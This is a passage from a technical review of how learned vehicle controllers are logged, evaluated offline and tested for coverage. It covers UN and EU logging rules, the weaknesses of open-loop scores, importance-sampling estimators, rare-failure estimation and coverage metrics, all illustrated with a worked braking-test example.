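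Bhattacharjya and colleagues use manifests, which list the exact inputs to each study, and digests of the source files and settings. Their checks recompute the timing and outcome of each mission from the recorded inputs. The researchers point out that these checks show the replays are consistent but do not independently reproduce the flight simulations, the networks' outputs or the hardware measurements. None of the checks would detect a measurement that was wrong when it was first recorded.

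### What the law makes manufacturers record

The main logging duty now in force for automated cars applies to driving on the road. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without driver input. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It requires a data storage system that logs certain events, including the lane-keeping system switching on or off, a request that the driver take over, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure.

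Each entry records the type of event, its reason where relevant, the date and the time. It must also make the software version identifiable. The time has to be accurate to within one second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 m. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The capacity suggested in a note to the regulation is 2,500 time stamps, enough for about six months of use. At the simulators' usual rate of 20 entries a second, 2,500 entries would cover just over two minutes.

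| Check | What it needs | What Regulation 157 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Feed observations to the controller | Observations, memory, seeds, controller version | Software version |
| Replay actions in the simulator | States and actions at every step | Neither |
| Apply a new pass rule | Every quantity in the rule | Recorded events only |
| Monitor a requirement | Quantities at short intervals | Order of events, without distances |
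| Restart with another action | Full state, memory, generator state | None of these |

An investigator could use these entries to check that an emergency manoeuvre preceded a collision, but not to find out whether the car braked hard enough. The entries have this limit because the regulation was not written for auditing controllers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group behind the storage rules wanted data for monitoring overall safety and for establishing when the automated system was in control. The regulation requires adequate protection against manipulation, and data that investigators can retrieve after a crash, but it does not prescribe hash chains or signatures. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, also asks manufacturers how to download the data and how long the car keeps them.

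A broader successor, Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027, CTV News reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The regulation also requires data storage. An April 2026 proposal for the storage annex, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Negotiators amended the data specifications again before the June vote.

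Fourteen seconds of images could show an investigator what was in front of the car. An auditor could use them to rerun the controller only if they were the same images the network had received, at the same rate and resolution, and the car had also saved the network's memory. Near misses are another gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group was still working out in spring 2026 what a near miss is and how recording one would help. In a test suite, near misses are the scenarios that the controller passes by a small margin, and an engineer would most want to examine those.

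CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from the European suppliers' association, warns that excessive data retention would needlessly raise storage costs. The concern is reasonable for raw images, since one uncompressed high-definition camera at 20 images a second produces about 450 gigabytes an hour. It is weaker for speeds, distances and commands, which take up very little space. In simulation, testers can often save the state and regenerate the images when needed, provided the same version of the simulator still runs.

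The European Union's AI Act has a wider record-keeping duty, which does not apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An amending law from July 2026 postponed these obligations, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

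A learned controller that serves as a safety component in road traffic management or electricity supply would fall into the stand-alone group. Article 12 mostly would not apply to cars, because the Act as adopted in 2024 leaves them to vehicle approval law and only requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account there. For the systems it covers, the article specifies the purposes of logging but not the fields a log must contain. A provider could therefore comply with a record of warnings, failures and software versions that does not fully support any of the five checks.

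### States that no run visited

Even a complete, signed log covers only the states that the runs reached. No scenario in the braking suite starts above 25 m/s, and the car never speeds up, so none of the 36 traces contains a higher speed. A controller that copies the stand-in up to 25 m/s but releases the brake above that speed would produce the same traces, so it would pass the controller and simulator checks at every step and receive the same verdicts and margins.

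Moghaddasi proves that if a program may represent any function, fitting it to the logged results of the actions taken leaves the values of the other actions undetermined. Real networks still output values for those actions, but these come from how the network generalises and not from the data. Four networks in the wildfire study predicted the team's overall results well but overstated the effect of individual actions by a factor of at least nine.

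An auditor who has both the log and the controller can also feed the controller observations that no run produced. At 30 m/s, the stand-in would brake and its faulty copy would not. The auditor will find the difference only by thinking to try 30 m/s, and the test shows a single action rather than what the car would do next.

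## Judging a new controller from an old controller's log

Judging a new controller from an old controller's log would save time and, on a real road, reduce risk. It is difficult because the log records what followed the old controller's actions, and the new controller may act differently.

### Distance from the recorded actions

The simplest approach is an open-loop test, which engineers often score with the mean squared error:

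error = (1/N) × Σ (recorded action − new controller's action)²

For a controller that plans a path, displacement error is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. Like other scores that compare a controller with a log, it assumes that the recorded actions were good, so the logs usually come from human drivers or an expert program. If the log comes from an old controller, a new controller that corrects one of the old one's faults gets a worse score because it departs from the log.

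An average also hides the pattern of the errors. A steering error that alternates between one degree left and one degree right has the same mean squared error as a constant error of one degree left. The alternating error makes the car wobble slightly, but the constant error takes the car described by Ghalan and colleagues out of its lane within two seconds.

Small errors can compound once the controller acts. Suppose a controller makes a mistake on 1% of the logged observations, and any mistake takes it into situations it never learned to handle, where it makes a mistake at every step. Over 100 steps, or five seconds of driving, an open-loop test finds one mistake on average. In a closed loop, the probability that the controller has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over the 100 steps gives an average of about 37 mistakes. Many real controllers recover better than this, but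 the open-loop error does not show which ones.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA and compared their steering errors with the share of trips they completed. Among the half with the lowest steering errors, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39 out of a possible 1. It rose to 0.77 when the test images included views from cameras turned left and right, which resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course. Two networks had similar steering errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one.

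On nuPlan, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two kinds of test ranked controllers in nearly opposite orders (scores out of 100):

| Controller | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score with log replay |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 |
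| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 42 | 93 |
| IDM (hand-written rules) | 38 | 76 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score although it receives no information about other road users. In one scenario it predicted the human driver's lane correctly, but its errors built up and it drove off the road. IDM lost open-loop points because it chose a different lane from the human, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Closed had some advantage in the closed-loop test because it chooses between possible paths with a scoring function similar to nuPlan's.

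The researchers then combined PDM-Closed with a network that adjusted only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of each plan to steer the car, so the driving did not change and the closed-loop score stayed at 93.

Newer benchmarks score a plan by what it would lead to, rather than by how closely it matches a person's. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives the controller one real set of sensor readings, moves the car along the resulting plan for four seconds while the other traffic moves as logged, and scores collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Across 151 controllers, this score matched closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. But the controller never has to respond to the results of its plan. A controller in *Driving on Registers* (2026) scored 94.6, close to the recorded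 human drivers' 94.8, but this does not show that it could drive as well as they do for longer than four seconds.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before testing any controller, they generated images from positions around the place where the human driver was after four seconds. The controller makes a new plan from each of these positions, and the positions nearest to the end of its first plan count most. The correlation with closed-loop scores rose from 0.83 to 0.89 across 83 controllers. But those controllers worked from maps and exact positions, so the study does not show how well the method predicts closed-loop driving for controllers that use camera images.

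*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results for eight controllers and found a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation for displacement error, measured on a separate set of seven controllers, was weak and not statistically significant. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM scores of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth on Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this to slow driving, which Bench2Drive penalises more heavily, so part of the disagreement comes from the scoring rules rather than the lack of a closed loop.

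A larger experiment gave weaker correlations. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a driving network on longer CARLA routes. Two error measures that had correlated at about 0.65 with success in the 2018 study now correlated at 0.22 and 0.56 with an overall driving score. Giving more weight to observations for which the network's output was more uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69, which still accounts for only about half of the variation in driving scores.

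Open-loop error is most useful for comparing versions of the same design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study of one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell steadily as the models grew. Engineers still need to check which error they are measuring. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared such errors with the results of 930 runs on a real robot arm. For some of the controllers, which were trained to predict noise added to recorded actions, the error in the predicted noise on unseen data and the error in the actions themselves moved in opposite directions during training.

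### Reweighting old runs

Off-policy evaluation uses one controller's runs to estimate the average score that another controller would get. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average score is the pass rate.

The basic method, importance sampling, requires an old controller that chose its actions partly at random, with known probabilities. Let π(a|o) be the probability that a controller chooses action a after observation o. Each logged run of T steps gets a weight, which is a product of ratios:

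w = [π_new(a₁|o₁) / π_old(a₁|o₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|o_T) / π_old(a_T|o_T)]

With n logged runs, where run i has score Gᵢ, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ

The probability of a whole run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action and of each response from the world. The starting states and the world's responses follow the same probabilities for both controllers, so they cancel in the ratio. The weight w is therefore exactly how many times likelier the run is under the new controller, and an engineer can compute it without a model of the physics. Averaged over everything the old controller might have done, the estimate is correct:

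Σ P_old(run) × [P_new(run) / P_old(run)] × G(run) = Σ P_new(run) × G(run)

The cancellation fails if the new controller can produce a run that the old one never could. Importance sampling therefore needs overlap, which means that in every situation the new controller can reach, the old controller must have had some chance of choosing each action the new one might choose. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the log needs to cover only the new controller's runs, not those of the best possible controller. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) point out in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* that more logs from the old controller do not help where overlap is missing.

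### Two actions over 20 steps

Even with full overlap, the weights can make the estimate useless. Suppose a controller chooses between actions A and B at each of 20 steps. The old controller chose each with probability 0.5, and the new one chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Each A in the log multiplies a run's weight by 1.8 and each B by 0.2. The average weight per step is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is

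0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

Over 20 independent steps, the average squared weight becomes 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800. As a rule of thumb, n weighted runs provide as much information as n divided by the average squared weight direct runs of the new controller. Five thousand logged runs therefore provide about a quarter as much information as one direct run.

The new controller chooses A at least 18 times in 68% of its runs, but the old controller did so in only about one run in 5,000. A log of 1,000 runs from the old controller has an 82% chance of containing no such run. If every run passes, the pass rate estimated from a log without such runs averages 32% instead of 100%. The estimator is still unbiased, because the occasional log that does contain such a run gives an estimate that is far too high.

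Importance sampling works better when the controllers are similar and the runs are short. If the new controller chose A with probability 0.6, the average squared weight over 20 steps would be only 2.2, and 5,000 logs would be worth almost 2,300 direct runs. But two minutes of driving at 20 steps a second has 2,400 steps, and the same difference between controllers would then give an average squared weight with 41 digits.

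### Ways to reduce the weights

An engineer can divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This gives the correct 100% in the example where every run passes. But it introduces a small bias, and a few heavily weighted runs can still dominate the result.

Per-step weighting uses the fact that an action cannot affect an earlier score. The score at step 5 is weighted by only the first five ratios, so its average squared weight in the example is about 12 instead of 19,800. This helps when the score builds up during the run, but not when the whole score is given at the last step.

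A third method, marginal importance sampling, replaces the product with a single ratio, which is how often the new controller would be in a given state and take a given action, divided by how often that pair appears in the data. This ratio need not grow with the length of the run. But the method requires an estimate of how often the new controller would visit each state, and the recorded state must include everything that affects what happens next.

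Model-based methods learn to predict outcomes from the log. One kind learns how the world responds to actions, then runs the new controller in a simulation of that world. Another, fitted Q evaluation, learns the score that would follow from taking a given action now and following the new controller afterward. Neither multiplies ratios, so their estimates may vary little from one log to another. But the estimates can all be wrong in the same way if the new controller reaches situations where the log has little data.

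A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses weighted runs to correct it. For a single step it averages

predicted score of the new controller + w × (actual score − predicted score of the logged action)

Suppose A actually passes 90% of the time and B 50%, but the model predicts 80% for A and 50% for B. The new controller chooses A nine times out of ten, so its predicted pass rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 77%. The old controller chose A in half of its runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and the prediction for them is too low by 0.1 on average, so the correction adds 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1, or 9 percentage points. The result, 86%, is the new controller's true pass rate.

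Given enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the action probabilities are right, according to *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026). But over many steps, the ratios still multiply wherever the model is wrong. The model can also have no effect on the estimate. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark based on debt collection, the estimated action probabilities made the model's terms cancel, which left plain importance sampling.

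| Method | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Whole-run or per-step weights | Action probabilities, with overlap at every step |
| Marginal importance sampling | Estimated visit frequencies, with overlap and a complete state |
| Model-based methods | Predictions wherever the new controller goes |
| Doubly robust | Action probabilities (with overlap) or the model |

### Controllers that never choose at random

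Many learned controllers are deterministic: they always return the same action for the same input. In the braking suite, the stand-in controller commands 0.412 at 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle. A new controller that commands 0.5 there has zero probability of choosing the logged action, so importance sampling gives the run a weight of zero. If the two controllers differ at some step in each of the 36 runs, the new controller's estimated pass rate is 0%, even if it would pass every solvable scenario. If they agree at every logged step, the old traces are also the new controller's traces, and no estimate is needed.

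An engineer could count nearby commands as matches by treating the new controller as if it added a little random variation to its output. The estimate then describes the randomised controller, which may pass scenarios that the real one fails. For this reason, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) keeps estimates for such smoothed rules separate from the others.

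Another workaround is to estimate the old controller's action probabilities and keep them above zero. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) gives uniformly random choice a 5% weight in its estimate. This prevents division by zero but adds no data on what happens after actions nobody took.

The old controller's log provides real overlap only if the controller sometimes acts at random while logging. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out which action probabilities would make later estimates most accurate, mainly for recommendation systems. Recommending an unsuitable film does little harm, but a car that brakes at random in traffic is dangerous. Random actions are safe in a simulator, but engineers can usually run the new controller itself there.

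### What recent tests of the estimators found

Li and colleagues tested three estimators on a task that also lasts 20 steps, in which a program moves around a grid of 15 squares to reach a goal. The old controller moved mostly at random and rarely came near the goal. The new one heads for the goal and has a true average score of 3.016. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates over 50 repetitions:

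| Logged runs | Marginal | Per-step | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 1,661.5 | 7.1 |
| 500 | 5.7 | 293.9 | 6.9 |

Ignoring the log and always answering zero would give a mean squared error of 9.1. With 100 logged runs, only the marginal method did better, and only slightly. The figure of 1,661.5 could come from a single estimate that was off by 288.

Adding five direct runs of the new controller to the 100 logged runs reduced the marginal method's error from 8.8 to 0.74. Five runs designed to visit the squares missing from the log reduced it to 0.085. The comparison omits a plain average of the direct runs, so it doesn't show how much the old log contributed.

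Learned models have done better with robot arms. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a grasping study in which estimates from logs ranked 15 models in nearly the same order as their real success rates (rank correlation 0.94). *RoboFQE* (2026) used 150 human demonstrations and 100 runs of a different controller to estimate how often three controllers would stack blocks successfully. Its estimates were closer to the real success rates (33.0%, 58.5% and 81.0%) than those of two systems that predict video, but three controllers are too few to show that the method would work for others.

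*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between the real success rates of six robot controllers and the rates predicted by a video-generating network. The network received each controller's sequence of actions, so the controllers never had to respond to the generated images. Errors that build up when a controller and a learned world respond to each other would not appear in this test.

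How a log marks the end of a run also affects the estimated success rate. In manipulation logs, a failed attempt can look the same as one the recorder cut off early, and *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) explains that this makes the estimate too low.

### Estimating rare failures

The rates of safety events are harder to estimate than average scores. If a log contains no collisions, importance sampling estimates a collision rate of zero for every new controller, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. The standard error would also be zero, because the estimate is the same for every run.

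A few logged collisions do little to make the estimate reliable. Suppose 10,000 logged runs include three collisions, with weights of 0.01, 0.2 and 40. The estimated collision rate is 0.4%. Without the third collision it would be 0.002%, so the result depends almost entirely on one run.

Li and colleagues also estimated a safety score from recorded human driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The new controller was a network trained in simulation, and its score fell whenever it left the road or overlapped another road user. The per-step and doubly robust estimates had typical errors above 10 in every setting, compared with about 0.04 for the marginal method. Increasing the log from 500 to 2,000 drives reduced the marginal method's error only from 0.040 to 0.038, which suggests that the drives lacked the relevant situations. Adding 100 direct runs of the new controller to a log of 1,000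 drives halved the error, to 0.019.

The score in that experiment also multiplied the weight of events by 0.9 for every tenth of a second that passed, so a collision five seconds into a drive counted about half a percent as much as one at the start. Even an accurate estimate of such a score therefore provides little information about late collisions.

Even an exact average can hide rare failures. If 95 runs out of 100 cause no damage and five cause damage of 100 units each, the average is 5, but the average over the worst ten runs is 50. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses this second figure, the conditional value at risk, and notes that a controller can keep its average damage within a limit while exceeding the same limit in its worst runs. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, warn that estimating this figure accurately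 can take many expensive direct runs. Estimating it from an old log is even harder if the new controller's worst runs are ones the old controller rarely or never produced.

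## Measuring coverage, and reasoning about the points between tests

Even if no run in a suite ends in a collision, testers need to know how much of the operational domain the runs exercised. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised, so the figure depends on which conditions the set includes. The 36 braking scenarios cover 100% of the combinations of the chosen speeds, gaps and frictions, but none of the frictions between 0.4 and 0.7.

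### Parameter values and their combinations

The simplest measure is the percentage of levels tested, where levels are the values the designer chose for each parameter. The braking suite has ten levels (four speeds, three gaps and three frictions), and four scenarios are enough to cover them all. Even at 100% coverage, 25 m/s may have been tested only on a dry road.

A stricter measure counts combinations of t values from different parameters. With t = 2, the braking suite has 12 pairs of a speed and a gap, 12 of a speed and a friction, and 9 of a gap and a friction, or 33 in all. Twelve well-chosen scenarios can include every pair. In this selection, each cell gives the friction:

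| Initial speed | Gap 40 m | Gap 60 m | Gap 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 15 m/s | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 20 m/s | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 25 m/s | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The twelve scenarios contain only 12 of the 36 possible triples. The stand-in controller passes ten of them. It fails the other two, 20 m/s from 40 m and 25 m/s from 60 m, both on the slippery road, but no controller could pass either one. In the full grid, the controller also fails four solvable scenarios. Each of these failures requires a particular combination of speed, gap and friction, and the twelve scenarios happen to include none of the four. A tester who set aside the two impossible scenarios would therefore report 100% pairwise coverage and a perfect score.

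The tester could have found the weakness by counting a pair only when it appears in a solvable scenario. In the table, 20 m/s and friction 0.4 occur together only in an impossible one. The solvable scenarios with that pair start from 60 m or 80 m, and the stand-in fails both, so a suite that covered the pair properly would have exposed it. (No controller can pass at 25 m/s with friction 0.4 from any of the three gaps, so that pair should not count towards the total.)

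Engineers test pairs of values because covering them takes relatively few scenarios. Six parameters with ten values each have a million combinations, but a suite that includes every pair may need little more than 100 scenarios, and one that includes every triple needs at least 1,000. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) cites the US standards institute NIST for the claim that combinations of at most four to six values trigger all failures.

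Later evidence on testing pairs of values is less encouraging. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that, in train-control software, suites that included every pair of values found 52% of deliberately inserted faults on average. Including every triple raised this to 57%, and including every combination of four values raised it to 60%. *Towards an Automated Unified Framework to Run Applications for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2019) examined an application in which pairs alone did not trigger most of the failures. Testing only pairs would probably miss failures in a braking controller too, because whether a car stops in time depends on speed, friction and distance together.

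Some researchers merge several counts into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026) sorts driving traces by features such as the type of interaction, the level of risk and the kind of failure, then computes

coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of single features) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

where α is between 0 and 1. Applied to the braking suite's parameters with α = 0.5, four scenarios that include every level and 12 of the 33 pairs would score 68%, although they contain only 11% of the triples. The weights are the tester's choice, and a single score doesn't show what is missing. Counting kinds of failure also has an odd effect: a controller that never fails leaves those categories empty, so better driving can lower the coverage.

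Coverage based on levels also leaves out everything between the chosen values. Volume coverage treats each tested scenario as representing a region around it and measures how much of the parameter space these regions fill. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) build a coverage measure on this idea in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, but they call it optimistic to assume that people will agree on how large a region one scenario represents.

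Coverage depends on how wide a range of conditions each scenario is assumed to represent. If each braking scenario represents everything within 2.5 m/s, 10 m of gap and 0.15 of friction, the 36 scenarios cover 100% of the ranges. If each represents everything within 1 m/s, 4 m and 0.05, they cover 40% of each range, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the volume. Neither figure is weighted by how often those conditions occur in use.

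### Situations in recorded traffic

A suite built from driving logs can also be judged by how well its scenarios represent those logs. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, studied this with highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the tested car and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories.

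One of their measures uses tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". If N is the number of scenarios in a category that carry a tag, then

tag coverage = sum of min(n, N) over all tags and categories / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The tester chooses n, the number of examples wanted for each combination. With n = 10, a combination with three examples contributes 0.3 and one with 500 contributes 1, so common situations can't make up for missing ones. The study had 18 tags and ten categories, and each of the 180 combinations had at least ten examples, so coverage at n = 10 was 100%.

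The researchers also found that about 75% of recorded moments belong to at least one scenario. In the other moments, no surrounding vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories describe, or there was no other vehicle. The researchers point out that adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%.

That change would add no recordings, so 100% means only that the list of categories accounts for everything in the data. A motorway recording can reach 100% without containing any pedestrians. Even full tag coverage depends on the list of tags, which in this study had cars and trucks as its vehicle types. These measures can help testers find gaps in a list of categories, but testers need other evidence that the recordings represent the operational domain.

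Classification trees describe situations by features that are either present or absent. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car at a junction that may or may not turn left, meet oncoming traffic and encounter a pedestrian. These three features give 2³, or eight, classes of scenario, and a recording of one left turn with an oncoming car and a pedestrian covers one class, or 12.5%. Twenty independent features would give over a million classes. The tree reduces the number by ruling out impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a road with one lane. At 100% coverage, every possible combination has occurred at least once, but the features in this example don't include distance, so every recorded pedestrian may have been 50 m away.

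A scene graph can also represent how road users relate to each other, with a node for each road user and an edge for each relation, such as "ahead of" or "gives way to". *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a graph-based approach to coverage. Testers can count how many patterns from a stated list have occurred, for example a car between a lorry and a cyclist. Unless the graph stores distances and speeds, even full coverage of the list leaves them out, and a cyclist 1 m from the car gives the same graph as one 5 m away.

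### States visited and neurons activated

Testers can also measure coverage from the traces, by dividing the possible states into cells and counting how many the runs visited. Each run then counts for every cell it visited, not only the one it started in. When the stand-in brakes from 25 m/s, for example, the car goes through many lower speeds at shorter gaps. The stand-in has no memory, so if testers restarted the car from any state on that trace, with the same friction, the rest of the run would be the same. If the original run passed, tests started from those states would therefore pass too.

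Many real controllers lack this property, which Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call determinacy in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They had eight open-source driving systems brake for an obstacle, then started each system from a speed it had passed through in an earlier run. Seven of the eight were inconsistent. Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to 27.5 m/s from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 m.

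Part of the explanation may be that the state includes more than speed and position. A car that is already braking has no delay before its brakes act, and at 27.5 m/s a car covers 26 m in 0.95 seconds. If that is the cause, including the brake pressure and the controller's memory in the recorded state would restore consistency, but would also create many more states to cover. In either case, a tester who counts every speed and position along one of Apollo's braking runs as covered would be wrong by up to 26 m.

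Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Even at 100% coverage, the tests may have exercised very few of the ways neurons act together. A handful of inputs might activate each of 100 neurons at least once, but those neurons have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive states.

*DeepTest* (2017) argued early on for using neuron coverage to test driving networks. It found that coverage varied with a network's steering output and concluded that coverage could guide the search for unusual cases. But that result shows only that different inputs activate different neurons, not that test suites with higher coverage find more faults.

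### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Larger suites usually have higher coverage and find more faults, so a useful study has to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of selected sets of inputs with the number of faults they revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. For two image-recognition networks, one coverage measure, based on how unusual the inputs are to the network, correlated positively with faults in only three of 30 configurations.

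There is less evidence from learned controllers. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) describes an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues in which networks learned to drive a simulated car up a hill. Higher neuron coverage went with lower scores, because the networks reached their highest coverage by exploring widely, which did not help them climb. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites the same experiment as one reason to doubt the measure. However, the experiment compared coverage with the networks' performance, not with the number of faults a test suite found.

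*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests failed more often when they covered more of the pathways through the network that its fault-finding method had marked as critical. This is a narrower measure than ordinary neuron coverage. The result suggests that coverage is more useful when testers first identify what is likely to go wrong.

Coverage of driving situations has also been a weak predictor of finding faults. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), a program generated road maps meant to include more kinds of situation. Coverage ranged from about 38% to 68%, but the share of runs that found a fault barely changed with it. At 37% coverage, about 71% of runs found at least one fault. The car's faults may have been common enough to appear almost anywhere, in which case the experiment gives little evidence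 about rare ones.

Another way to judge a suite is mutation testing, which means inserting faults on purpose and checking whether the tests detect them. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes inserting faults into the messages between a driving system's parts, for instance by hiding an obstacle for one second. The suite detects a fault if running the tests with the fault produces a safety violation that did not occur without it.

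In the braking suite, hiding the obstacle for the first second makes the stand-in crash at 25 m/s from 40 m on the dry road, where it normally stops with about 4 m to spare. All nine scenarios at 10 m/s would still pass, so a suite of only those nine would miss the fault even though it includes every gap and friction. Shin's proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, and it is unclear whether tests that detect simple inserted faults also detect complicated real ones. But unlike a coverage figure of 68%, an undetected fault gives engineers something specific to fix in the suite.

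### How far a pass extends

None of these measures justifies a claim about untested conditions. Such a claim needs an assumption about how the controller behaves between tests. The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the conditions cannot change the safety margin much.

Let m(p) be the margin when a parameter has the value p, and suppose that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of p. For a tested value q and an untested value p,

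m(p) ≥ m(q) − L × |p − q|

The untested run is guaranteed to pass if the right-hand side is positive, which means the tested margin is larger than L times the distance between the two values. When tests are Δ apart, every point between them is within Δ/2 of a test, so all the runs between them will pass if each test has a margin above L × Δ/2.

Suppose the margin can change by at most 3 m for each m/s of initial speed, and the tests are 5 m/s apart. The interval between two neighbouring tests is covered if each has a margin of more than 3 × 2.5, or 7.5 m. A larger margin at one test can also make up for a smaller one at the other, because the two only have to add up to more than L × Δ, which is 15 m here. Margins of 12 m and 4 m therefore cover the interval, with at least 0.5 m left at the worst point.

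The stand-in aims to stop 5 m from the obstacle, so its margin never reaches 7.5 m. A smaller L solves the problem if someone can justify it. Starting from 60 m with friction 0.7, the stand-in's margin is about 4.5 m at 20 m/s and 2.3 m at 25 m/s. Its formula gives a steepest slope of about 0.8 m per m/s over that range, so each test needs a margin of about 2 m, and both have it. A tester with only the two margins would estimate the slope as (4.5 − 2.3) / 5, or 0.44, about half its largest value.

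Friction is harder to cover. From 20 m/s and 60 m, each 0.1 drop in friction reduces the stand-in's margin by up to 5 m, until the margin reaches zero at a friction of about 0.53. The test at friction 0.7 therefore guarantees a pass only down to about 0.61. The car also stops in time between 0.61 and 0.53, but proving that by this argument would require another test.

With several parameters, the allowances add up. The margin at each test has to exceed

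L₁ × Δ₁/2 + L₂ × Δ₂/2 + …

so every extra parameter requires both another dimension of tests and closer spacing in the existing ones. Suppose that ten values would be enough if only one of six parameters varied. If all six vary, matter equally and have to share the same margin, each needs about 60 values instead of ten, and the full grid grows from a million tests to 60⁶, or about 47 billion.

The argument depends on L being correct, and tests cannot establish that. A network may change its output abruptly, as the second braking controller does when it stops braking above 22 m/s. If such a change affected only a narrow band of conditions, the controller could fail within that band even though the tests on either side had large margins.

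Engineers can use a network's weights to calculate an upper limit on how fast its output changes with its input, but this limit is often far higher than the actual rate. The closed loop can also enlarge small differences in the starting conditions, just as it does between reruns. If a difference could grow by 1% in each 0.05-second step, it could grow almost 400-fold over a 30-second run, so even a controller with smooth outputs can have a margin that changes steeply with the starting conditions.

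### When passing a hard test implies passing an easier one

Monotonicity is an alternative to smoothness. It assumes that if a controller passes one scenario, it also passes any scenario that is easier in every respect. This requires only an order of difficulty, not a value of L. In the braking suite, a scenario becomes easier with a lower speed, a larger gap or more friction.

The stand-in's results fit this order. If testers could rely on it, passes in these five scenarios would imply all the others:

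| Initial speed | Gap | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 40 m | 0.4 |
| 15 m/s | 80 m | 0.4 |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 0.7 |
| 25 m/s | 60 m | 0.7 |
| 25 m/s | 40 m | 0.9 |

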